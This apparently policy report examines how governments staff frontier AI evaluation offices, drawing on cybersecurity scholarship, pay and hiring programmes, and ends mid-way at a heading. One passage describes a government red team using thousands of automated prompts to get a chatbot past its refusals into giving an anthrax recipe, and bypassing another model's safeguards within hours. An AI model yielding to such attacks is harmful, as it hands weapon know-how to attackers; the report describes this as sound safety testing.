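# How governments can staff the evaluation of frontier AI: lessons from cybersecurity workforce programmes

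## What government AI evaluators do and how their offices are staffed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the features that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The companies that build frontier models evaluate them before release, and since 2023 governments have done so too, in their own offices. Rishi Sunak, who created Britain's office as prime minister, said the reason was that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from inside the office, published in The Star, 2026).

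Government AI evaluation offices are small and compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. Governments faced a similar shortage in cybersecurity more than two decades ago. They responded with scholarships tied to government service, special pay, temporary assignments and university programmes. Whether any of these measures would work for AI evaluation depends partly on what evaluators do and how many a government needs.

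### One evaluation, from access to report

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier AI, published the results of a test named Zero Energy. The test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help.

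British and American evaluators depend on companies to give them models voluntarily, ideally before release, while there is still time to fix problems found in testing. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had received two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, according to the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In the EU, by contrast, access would become mandatory where necessary from August 2026, according to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office*.

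Access also comes in degrees. For Zero Energy, UK AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, because it wanted to measure what the models could do and not how often they refused. How much else evaluators get to see is less clear. On its own website UK AISI claims privileged access to companies' development approaches, while The Star reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Arranging access is mostly work for policy staff and lawyers, but they need enough machine learning to know which version of a model to ask for. At CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, a Partnerships team manages the agreements with companies, as NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent agency.)

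Evaluators then have to build the tests. UK AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute kept making its tests harder. It began with questions put to a chatbot, then moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and later to simulated attacks with many steps. One of these simulations, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses, so a model has to find unintended ones.

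Building such a range takes penetration testers, network engineers and security researchers who know how real company networks fail. Almost none of that knowledge applies to biology. CAISSI's chemistry and biology team creates benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) for models that predict and design biological molecules, and it consults specialists elsewhere in government and industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to come from partnerships with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already employ the experts.

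Running the test requires software engineers and machine-learning researchers. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps, so evaluators try many set-ups to find the one that brings out the model's full ability. They also need enough computing power. UK AISI warned in a briefing, summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

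After a test, evaluators read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning, according to IFP, to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. Someone also has to catch the evaluators' own mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). But UK AISI disclosed that the range had no active defenders and that a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start. Without these caveats, a minister would get too strong an impression of the model's abilities.

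Testing safeguards is a different job from testing capability, and is done by a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The Star describes four of UK AISI's specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Most of this work is adversarial machine-learning research, but a biologist has to judge whether a recipe would work.

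UK AISI shares its results with several audiences. AI companies are the first to hear about faults in their safeguards, so that they can repair them. Other findings go to the NCSC, which turns them into advice for businesses. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. UK AISI shares some research only with certain agencies and companies. The institute also needs to report quickly, and it published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

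Ministers need short, carefully worded advice. On 30 November 2026 UK AISI published a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's central judgement, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors introduced it with the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". Burnham read the judgement to a parliamentary committee, including this caveat. The same day, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement on keeping humans in control. Advice that a minister may act on within hours has to be written by policy staff who understand the experiments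 or scientists who can write for ministers, and both are hard to find.

### The three main offices

UK AISI dates from November 2023, when Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory power. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, alongside policy, operations and strategy teams, and funding of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. MLex (2025) reported that it had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million in October but did not specify the period it would cover.

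The American centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its mandate towards national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its six teams cover the security of AI agents, real-world performance, chemistry and biology, cyber, general frontier assessment, and partnerships. None was hiring at the end of September 2026.

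Money clearly constrains the centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That article, an Associated Press story, also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. The centre's funding has not changed in three fiscal years. ARI (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the $10 million with the $55 million Congress gives the centre's parent agency, NIST, for all its AI research and the $1.85 billion it gives NIST as a whole.

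The EU AI Office is a different kind of body because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. The European Commission established it by a decision of 24 January 2024, ahead of the Act. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions, and the Office does this work on its behalf. Its staff therefore includes many lawyers, economists and policy specialists.

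In mid-2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that by August its two enforcement units, one for compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, employed 71 people, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. Neither the safety figure nor the enforcement figure is a count of technical staff, but the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two hiring rounds in 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would be about a fifth of the 140 staff, so a technical share between 20% and 30% seems a fair guess.

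The EU AI Office has grown slowly. In May 2024, the Commission said the office would start work that June with more than 140 people (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024), but it took about two years to reach that number. Pour Demain, a European think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Even if all 40 of next year's posts were filled, the two enforcement units would still fall well short of that.

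### What a properly staffed office would cost

The most detailed public estimate of an evaluation office's needs comes from IFP, which costed the American centre in 2026, when it was still CAISI. A limited centre, able to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. A fully equipped one, able to do everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks of it, would need $84 million. IFP built the larger figure up from four kinds of work:

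| Work | Yearly cost in the equipped centre |
|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Distributing findings, international standards, industry liaison | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracting and computing | about $32 million |

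The assumptions are simple enough to check. Each post costs about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and the agency's running costs. There is one support post for every six to ten technical ones. IFP adds 10% to the pay bill for other overhead, then a further 10% of that larger sum for outside contracts and 8% for computing. On these assumptions each post ends up costing

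$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 a year.

Dividing the budgets by that figure gives about 185 posts for the equipped centre and 57 for the limited one. The current $10 million appropriation would pay for about 22. These headcounts are rough, since IFP applies one salary to all staff, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior scientists.

Two of IFP's assumptions now look doubtful, and either error would make its figure of $84 million too low. IFP expected that evaluations could "run for many years" before needing major updates, so engineers could build a first wave and then move on to other work. Zero Energy belongs to a series of ranges that UK AISI began after April 2026, and models had beaten it by the start of December. UK AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer", as Shanklin noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity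 test in five hours* (2026). If tests become obsolete within months, the engineers can never move on. The 8% for computing is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's warning about cheap tests.

IFP's figure also calls for caution because IFP campaigns for a larger budget and signed ARI's letter asking Congress for one. Still, the figure is not out of line with other proposals. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to the limited version. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whose bill would write the centre into law at $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

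### How many people an office has to hire

A budget buys posts, but people leave them. In an office of steady size, arrivals match departures, and this gives a formula:

headcount = entrants per year × average years stayed.

An office of 100 people who stay two years on average loses about half of them each year, so it has to hire about 50 a year to keep its size. If they stay four years, it has to hire about 25. Doubling the average stay raises headcount as much as doubling recruitment. The equipped American centre, with about 185 posts, would need about 93 hires a year if staff stayed two years and 46 if they stayed four.

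A growing office has to replace the people who leave as well as fill its new posts. If staff at the EU's two enforcement units stay four years on average, about 18 of the 71 leave each year, so adding 40 posts in 2027 would take about 58 hires.

Offices with the same average length of stay can have staff with very different levels of experience. Suppose that in one office everybody leaves after exactly two years, while in another half the recruits leave after six months and the rest after three and a half years. Both offices average two years and hire at the same rate, but only the second ever has anyone with three years' experience. In any job that takes time to learn, shorter stays also mean that a larger share of the staff are still learning. If learning the job took six months, for example, an office of 100 would have about 25 learners at any moment with two-year stays, and 12 or 13 with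 four-year stays.

### Why compare it with cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the nearest precedent because governments have struggled to hire for it for much the same reasons. The skill is scarce, and rich private employers compete for it. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. Secrecy further reduces the number of eligible candidates in both fields. CAISSI requires its employees to be US citizens, and UK AISI works with the national security agencies on findings that it does not publish. The two occupations also overlap, since a person who can build a cyber range is already a cybersecurity specialist. Cybersecurity programmes are also old enough to have a track record, unlike anything designed for AI evaluators so far.

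The comparison with cybersecurity may be misleading about scale. The US government employs tens of thousands of cybersecurity staff across nearly every agency, because every agency has networks to defend. A graduate rejected by one agency can apply to another. Only a handful of public employers in the world hire people to evaluate frontier models, and the American one, CAISI, has money for a few dozen people at most. Several hundred graduates a year would be a modest output for a cybersecurity scholarship programme, but far more than CAISI could hire.

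Cybersecurity jobs are also more standardised than evaluation jobs. Agencies can describe a network defender's work well enough for colleges to teach it and personnel offices to recruit for it. An evaluator's work changes with each generation of models, as the short life of Zero Energy suggests, and a two-year course could be out of date before its first students finish. Cybersecurity programmes therefore provide better evidence on how people respond to pay, contracts and obligations than on what to teach evaluators or how many to train.

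There are four competing views on how to staff these offices. The first is that government should pay for students' degrees in return for a fixed period of service, because it can recruit people early in their careers whom it could never outbid companies for later. The second is that the offer itself is the problem, and that an office could attract and keep experienced people if it paid closer to market rates and hired in weeks. The third is that short stays are unavoidable in such a fast-moving field, so government should organise itself around a steady flow of specialists on secondment, who work there temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere. The fourth is that government need not employ most evaluators, provided that universities train them and independent institutions do much of the testing.

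## Training students in return for government service

A scholarship for service pays for a student's degree in return for a fixed period of government work. It lets government recruit without bidding against AI companies, because students sign before companies have made them an offer, at an age when free tuition and a living allowance matter a lot to them.

Supporters also argue that scholarships may increase the number of experts in the country, whereas hiring them away from other employers does not. In the United States the shortage is sharpest among citizens, since many security-sensitive posts are closed to everyone else. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds research and science education, studied the case for an AI scholarship at Congress's request. Its report estimated that citizens and permanent residents earn only about half of American master's degrees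 in computer science and 40% of the doctorates (NSF, 2024).

A scholarship can also shorten the wait between graduation and starting work, because an agency that takes the student as a summer intern can start the background check while the student is still at university. Two of the officials NSF interviewed thought that slow federal hiring drives candidates away, and security clearances slow it further.

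The service obligation, a contractual duty to work for government for a set time or repay the cost of training, is meant to stop graduates from taking the free degree and going straight to a company. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who champions a Defense Department scheme of this kind, calls the exchange "mutually beneficial" in her office's press release *Gillibrand Criticizes Trump Administration Policy That Hurts Students* (2025). The student gets a free education and the promise of a good job, and the government gets staff it badly needs. The sponsors of an earlier Senate bill wanted to extend this arrangement to AI because agencies were struggling to recruit, according to FedScoop's *Senate bill looks to boost AI talent in government*.

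### How the CyberCorps contract works

The main American example is the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service programme, which enrolled its first 31 students in 2001. NSF runs it with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, and the Department of Homeland Security. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2014. The terms below come from that law, *Federal Cyber Scholarship-for-Service Program* in the U.S. Code, and from NSF's 2026 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*.

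NSF pays students through universities, which apply for grants. Each applicant must show that it already has a strong programme in cybersecurity or AI. Outside experts review the applications, and a member of staff at each winning university runs the scheme there. A grant lasts three years, is worth up to $2.5 million and typically supports two cohorts of students.

The university then selects students on merit, not financial need. They must be US citizens or permanent residents and study full time. Most are in the last two years of a bachelor's degree, or taking a master's or a research doctorate. Oregon State University's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service* asks applicants for a statement, a résumé, three references and a signed affirmation of the scholarship's terms. Students must also agree to a background investigation. Before any money is paid, the university explains the terms and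 has the student sign a forgivable loan note or a similar agreement, so the scholarship is in effect a loan that government service cancels.

The scholarship covers tuition and compulsory fees for up to three years. It also pays a stipend of $27,000 a year to undergraduates and $37,000 to graduate students, plus $6,000 a year for travel, books, certifications and a laptop. Students pay for housing and meals out of the stipend.

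In the summer, students intern at a government organisation, which pays them. According to NSF's *FAQ* on the programme, students must find these internships, and later their jobs, themselves. NSF and OPM help by providing webinars, a website where students post their résumés, and a job fair near Washington, which 946 students attended in January 2025.

Graduates have a large advantage over other applicants because an agency can hire them without open civil-service competition, through an "excepted appointment". Once they have served their term, the agency can make them permanent, again without a competition. In practice, agencies choose whether to use this shortcut, so graduates are not guaranteed a job, even though the wording of the law is that an agency "shall appoint" them.

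Graduates have 18 months to start a qualifying job. Those who miss the deadline and get no extension must repay their scholarship, according to *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. Students therefore bear the risk that the government is not hiring, as happened in 2025.

Graduates must work for as long as the scholarship funded them. The work must be in cybersecurity or, since 2026, AI, and they must complete it within five years of entering the service phase. They can work for federal agencies, Congress, state, local and tribal governments, or some non-profit organisations tied to those governments. They can also teach at participating universities.

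A graduate who leaves in the first year of service owes the whole scholarship. After that the debt shrinks in proportion to the time served:

amount owed = scholarship × (1 − years served ÷ years required).

A graduate who received a two-year scholarship worth $130,000 owes all of it if they quit after eleven months of service, but only $65,000 if they quit after twelve. The university works out the sum and tries to collect it. If the graduate does not pay, the debt becomes a federal student loan, with interest running from the date of the award. NSF can waive the debt in cases of extreme hardship.

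The contract does more to recover the government's money than to keep the agency staffed. The university keeps up to 5% of what it recovers and the rest goes to the US Treasury, so the agency that lost the employee gets nothing. The cost of leaving is also known in advance, and an AI company that wanted a graduate badly enough could cover the $65,000 with a signing bonus. The obligation is therefore more likely to keep graduates whose next best offer is an ordinary IT job than the few whom frontier AI companies would compete to hire.

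### Who the students are and where they go

By October 2025 the programme had enrolled 6,146 students, of whom 5,341 had graduated, according to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). It operated at 106 institutions in 41 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Its budget was about $63 million in fiscal year 2024 and $72 million in 2025. Between 2018 and 2025 about 55% of graduates earned master's degrees, 40% bachelor's degrees and only 3.5% doctorates.

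By law, NSF should steer at least 70% of graduates to federal executive agencies, at most 10% to teaching at participating universities, and at most 20% to the other permitted employers. NSF counts federally funded research centres in that last group. These laboratories and institutes work mainly for government but are run by universities, companies or non-profits.

The programme has had difficulty meeting the executive-branch quota. GAO reported that 64% of the graduates placed by October 2021 had gone to executive agencies and 24% to research centres and national laboratories. Congress had lowered the quota from 80% to 70% earlier that year.

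The largest employers are mostly military or intelligence bodies:

| Employer | Graduates hired, 2001–2025 |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | 846 |
| US Navy | 443 |
| MITRE Corporation (a non-profit that runs federal research centres) | 355 |
| US Air Force | 256 |
| US Army | 234 |
| Sandia National Laboratories | 207 |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | 142 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 135 |
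| Federal Bureau of Investigation | 113 |

The National Security Agency has hired about one in six of the programme's graduates. NIST, the parent agency of the American AI testing centre, is not among the top 15 employers on NSF's list. This is unsurprising, since NIST writes standards and does not defend large networks, but it means the programme's closest ties are with other employers.

### What an obligated year costs

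By January 2022 the programme had awarded about $621 million for 4,707 scholarships, which is roughly $132,000 each. If the average scholarship lasted two years, the government paid

$132,000 ÷ 2 = $66,000 for each year of service owed.

The two-year average is an assumption. Scholarships can last up to three years. An average of two and a half years would lower the figure to about $53,000, while an average of 18 months would raise it to $88,000.

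The estimate is probably too low for a scholarship awarded today, because it adds up two decades of spending without adjusting for inflation. Under the 2026 rules, a graduate student can cost $55,000 a year before tuition: $37,000 for the stipend, $6,000 for the professional allowance and up to $12,000 for the university's project costs. Tuition of $25,000 would bring the total to $80,000. Both the original estimate and this total are for service owed, and some students never serve.

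The government also has to pay the graduate a salary. NSF reports an average of about $85,000 among 1,387 people who graduated between 2020 and 2025. Adding $66,000 gives a cost of about $150,000 for each obligated year. That is well below the average salary of $195,200 in IFP's costing of the American centre, but IFP's average includes senior scientists, while the scholarship graduates are beginners.

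The best argument for funding a scholarship instead of adding $66,000 a year to the graduate's pay is that a student without savings may value the money more than a graduate with several job offers would. The scholarship may also lead someone to take a degree they would otherwise have skipped, which a higher salary offered after graduation cannot do. The value of the scheme depends heavily on how long people stay, because the government pays no further training costs for service beyond the obligation. If a graduate owes two years but stays for six, the scholarship costs $22,000 for each year worked.

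Scholarships would cost an evaluation office little. IFP's fully equipped centre, with about 185 posts, would need about 46 recruits a year if staff stayed four years on average. If half of them came through two-year scholarships, funding 23 new students a year would cost about $3 million annually at CyberCorps' historical average cost per student, or less than 4% of the centre's $84 million budget. At any time 46 staff, a quarter of the office, would be working under a service obligation. At its present budget, though, the centre can afford only about 22 staff and would need five or six recruits a year from all sources.

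### Looser and tighter contracts

The US Defense Department's Cyber Service Academy offers a similar deal, in which students owe one year of service for each year of funding, but they must work for the department itself. The scholarship is more generous, covering room, board and health care as well as tuition. The department budgets over $100,000 a year for each student, according to the letter to the defense secretary that Gillibrand's office published, so each year of service owed also costs over $100,000. As with CyberCorps, the US Code allows the department to hire these graduates without open competition.

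The same scheme is also open to people who already work for the department, but they owe much longer service. Guidelines from the Department of Defense for 2022–23 required civilian employees to serve five years after any graduate programme. A master's degree at the Air Force Institute of Technology takes 18 months, so these employees owed more than three years of work for each year of study. They kept their full salary while they studied, which helps explain why some accepted these terms. This version would appeal to an evaluation office because applicants have already passed the security checks and shown some liking for government work, and supervisors have to vouch for their performance.

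Israel's Talpiot programme imposes an even stricter service obligation. Since 1979, the Israeli military has selected a few dozen exceptional recruits a year, who spend about three years on a demanding science degree and then serve for about six more. They are soldiers, so they cannot repay the cost and leave. The military can require this because Israel has conscription and most of the recruits would have had to serve anyway. A civilian evaluation office in Britain or the United States could not offer a comparable incentive or compel recruits to stay.

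Britain's CyberFirst bursary was a much lighter arrangement. The National Cyber Security Centre launched it in 2016, offering undergraduates £4,000 a year and paid summer training. Even if graduates had to repay a full three-year bursary, the £12,000 would be too little to keep those whom technology companies wanted to hire. In 2025 the British government announced TechFirst, a larger programme that builds on CyberFirst and aims to spread technical skills through the whole economy, not only to staff government.

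A strict service contract keeps people longer but may put off the strongest applicants, who have the most to lose by committing the early years of their careers. CyberCorps asks for a modest commitment, and most of its students go on to take a qualifying job. A scheme for AI evaluators that required five or six years of service would probably attract weaker applicants, unless it offered something that companies cannot, such as access to unreleased models from several developers at once.

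### The extension to AI

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to report on whether the government needed an AI scholarship for service, and authorised NSF to create one once it had submitted the report. The provision, which is part of *Graduate STEM education* in the U.S. Code, closely follows the terms of CyberCorps: students receive up to three years of funding, serve for an equal period, and repay the money if they default. It differs in that it requires NSF to give priority to executive agencies without setting percentages, and allows graduates to serve by teaching AI in public schools. NSF must also update the programme at least every two years to keep up with the technology.

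The 2024 report concluded that the need was real. NSF estimated that the federal government had between 10,400 and 16,800 workers with AI skills in 2023. It then projected how many civilians the government would have to hire in 2028 by adding the growth of this workforce to the number of people leaving it. In the moderate scenario the workforce grows by 17.6% in five years, and in the accelerated one it doubles.

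To estimate supply, NSF started with about 5,000 AI-related degrees awarded in 2022 and assumed 72% growth by 2028. About 6,600 of the 2028 graduates would be citizens or permanent residents. NSF assumed that 5% of them would work in government, the current share among people with computer science degrees, which gives 329 graduates. The table compares this number with the projected hires in the grades that new graduates usually enter.

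| Degree | Graduates expected to enter government in 2028 | Hires needed, moderate growth | Hires needed, accelerated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 244 | 130–193 | 412–614 |
| Master's | 70 | 188–281 | 599–893 |
| Doctorate | 15 | 75–112 | 237–354 |

With moderate growth, there is no shortage of people with bachelor's degrees. The case for scholarships at that level depends on much faster growth, which looked more likely in 2024 than it does after the federal job cuts of 2025. In both scenarios, the government is short of people with master's degrees and doctorates.

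Copying CyberCorps would help fill the gap in master's graduates but do little for the gap in doctorates. CyberCorps enrolled 573 students between January 2024 and October 2025, or about 330 a year. A yearly intake of that size, with the programme's usual mix of degrees, would produce about 180 people with master's degrees, enough to cover most or all of the moderate shortfall of 118 to 211. It would produce only 11 or 12 people with doctorates, against a shortfall of 60 to 97. Some of the officials NSF interviewed thought that evaluation in particular would need people with doctorates. NSF proposed separate fellowships for doctoral students, which it wanted to supply university teachers as well as government staff.

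NSF acknowledged that these projections are rough. Few universities label their AI degrees consistently, so NSF had to guess, for instance, that up to a quarter of computer science students choose an AI concentration where one is offered. It also left out physicists, statisticians and others who move into AI without an AI degree. The interviews support the same conclusion as the figures but are limited evidence. Officials from ten federal agencies and research centres said a scholarship would or might help them, and five of the eleven universities interviewed thought it would be an important incentive for their students to enter government.

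NSF proposed to build the AI programme in stages. The first year would cover the security of AI and the use of AI in cybersecurity, where it could rely on CyberCorps' existing network. Years two to seven would add "core AI" professionals, data engineers and people who combine AI with another field.

In February 2026 NSF renamed its CyberCorps programme CyberAICorps, or CyberAI SFS, and published a call for proposals (NSF 26-503). It announced the first awards, to 14 universities, on 28 July, according to MeriTalk. If all 14 received the maximum grant and each student cost $160,000 over two years, the awards would pay for roughly 200 students.

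### Security specialists or evaluators?

The new programme mainly trains people to use AI in cybersecurity and to protect AI systems from attack. It does not aim to train people to evaluate frontier models. The call for proposals lets universities choose between two focus areas. In the first, students take at least four cybersecurity courses and two in AI, and learn to use AI to defend networks. In the second, they take at least four AI courses and two in cybersecurity, and learn to secure AI systems and the infrastructure around them. NSF's list of winners reflects these priorities. Arizona State University will train "AI-augmented" cybersecurity scholars, the University of Central Florida will work on secure AI for space and defence, and Vanderbilt University's project is on secure and trustworthy AI.

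The second focus area overlaps with evaluation, because someone who learns how attackers fool a model, poison its training data or steal it has learned much of what a red team needs to test safeguards. Graduates of the first area could help to build cyber ranges like those of UK AISI. But NSF does not ask universities to teach students in either area how to measure whether a model can help make a biological weapon, how to bring out a model's full ability with scaffolding, or how to tell whether a test result is sound, although its rules would allow it.

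In 2023, officials from three agencies told NSF that people who can test and validate AI systems would become increasingly important, and one suggested a central testing office to advise smaller agencies. The 2024 report listed specialists in AI oversight and safety among those the government would probably need. But NSF has so far carried out only the first stage of its plan, and that stage does not include evaluation.

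The scholarship's institutional link to NIST is also weak. The 2022 law said NSF should set up an AI scholarship with several officials, including the director of NIST, but the 2026 call for proposals lists only OPM and the Department of Homeland Security as partners in managing the programme. The American testing centre could still hire the graduates, and a job there should satisfy their service obligation because the centre belongs to an executive agency and does AI work. However, the centre accepts only US citizens, while the scholarship is also open to permanent residents.

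Scholarships also take years to produce staff. A student who started a two-year master's degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in mid-2028 and could take until the end of 2029 to find a post. One test, UK AISI's Zero Energy range, lasted less than eight months. Sound training in machine learning and security should outlast any particular test, and somebody will have to do this work in 2029 too, which is a good argument for scholarships as a long-term investment. But they cannot help an office that is short of staff now.

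NSF could probably add evaluation to the programme without a new law, by making it a third focus area when it next revises the rules. A bill that Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in April, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would give the American testing centre a basis in law for six years and authorise $10 million for it in fiscal year 2027, the same as it receives now. The bill also includes AI scholarships and fellowships, which NSF would run. Even if Congress passed both parts, the centre could offer graduates few posts on that budget.

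## Paying more and hiring faster

Many experienced evaluators already work for AI companies. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, measures what the company's new models can do and works on safeguards against misuse, which is close to what UK AISI does. Supporters of higher pay and faster hiring argue that government should recruit these people directly. A student who started a scholarship in 2026 may not begin work until 2029, while someone who already evaluates models for a company could be useful within weeks.

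The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, makes a version of this argument in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. It blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell shares in technology companies. Federal managers must ordinarily score and rank applicants by a fixed procedure. This was meant to prevent favouritism, but the institute argues that it now mainly causes delay.

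The case for paying more is strongest for a small office. A government cannot match company salaries for tens of thousands of network defenders, but it could for a hundred evaluators. Experience also matters a great deal in evaluation. Someone who has run many tests is more likely to notice a flawed one, and an office staffed only by beginners has nobody to teach them.

### The pay gap, like for like

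Many of the figures quoted for AI pay are poor guides to what an evaluator gives up by working for government. The America First Policy Institute cites a reported offer of $1.5 billion from Meta, and median earnings of over $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Offers like Meta's go to a handful of star researchers. The median comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects employees' total pay, which usually includes shares. It is fairer to compare advertised salaries for similar work in the same country.

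The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* lists five pay levels for technical staff, from £65,000 to £145,000. In January 2026 Anthropic, also in London, offered a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000 for a researcher to stress-test the safety of its models. By the middle of the year the range for the same job was £260,000 to £370,000 (Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*). The company also advertised for security engineers in London at £240,000 to £325,000 (Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* (2026)).

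The general pay scale for US federal staff was capped at $195,200 in 2025 and is capped at $197,200 in 2026 (OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*). In Washington, an employee reaches the cap halfway up the top grade, so the last five of its ten steps all pay the same. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, advertised a research scientist job paying up to the cap in December 2025 (NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*) and a technical staff job paying up to the cap two months later (NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*). OpenAI pays $380,000 to $500,000 for comparable work (*Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*; *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*). It offers $325,000 to someone who works out how models could cause severe harm (*Threat Modeler, Preparedness*), and it advertised $555,000 for the head of its Preparedness team (Business Today, 2025).

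The table compares the midpoints of these ranges. Matching the levels takes some guesswork, because employers define seniority differently.

| Level and country | Government salary | Company salary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, UK | UK AISI Level 3: £65,000–£75,000 | Anthropic fellow: about £120,000 (annual rate) | 1.7 |
| Experienced researcher, UK | UK AISI Levels 5–6: £105,000–£135,000 | Anthropic alignment researcher: £260,000–£370,000 | 2.6 |
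| Senior engineer, UK | UK AISI Level 7: £145,000 | Anthropic senior security engineer: £240,000–£325,000 | 1.9 |
| Experienced researcher, US | CAISI frontier assessment: $121,785–$197,200 | OpenAI safety evaluations researcher: $380,000–$500,000 | 2.8 |
| Head of team, US | Ceiling of the general scale: $197,200 | OpenAI Head of Preparedness: $555,000 | 2.8 |

Companies therefore pay experienced people roughly two to three times as much in salary alone. OpenAI's posts and Anthropic's research post also come with equity (a share in the company's ownership), but the employers do not state its value. UK AISI's pension narrows the gap a little. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. That is about £22,000 a year at the top two levels.

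For junior staff, the comparison is with Anthropic's fellowship in AI security, a four-month research placement open to people without previous experience. Anthropic pays fellows £2,310 a week in Britain and $3,850 in the United States. The American rate is about $200,000 a year, more than the federal pay cap for staff with decades of service. A fellowship is not a permanent job, but over 40% of fellows in earlier rounds received a full-time offer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the federal cap, although this counts total compensation and not just salary.

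The pay gap is also growing. The federal pay ceiling rose by 1% between 2025 and 2026, while the top of Anthropic's salary range for its London researchers rose by more than a third in about six months.

### How UK AISI got round the rules

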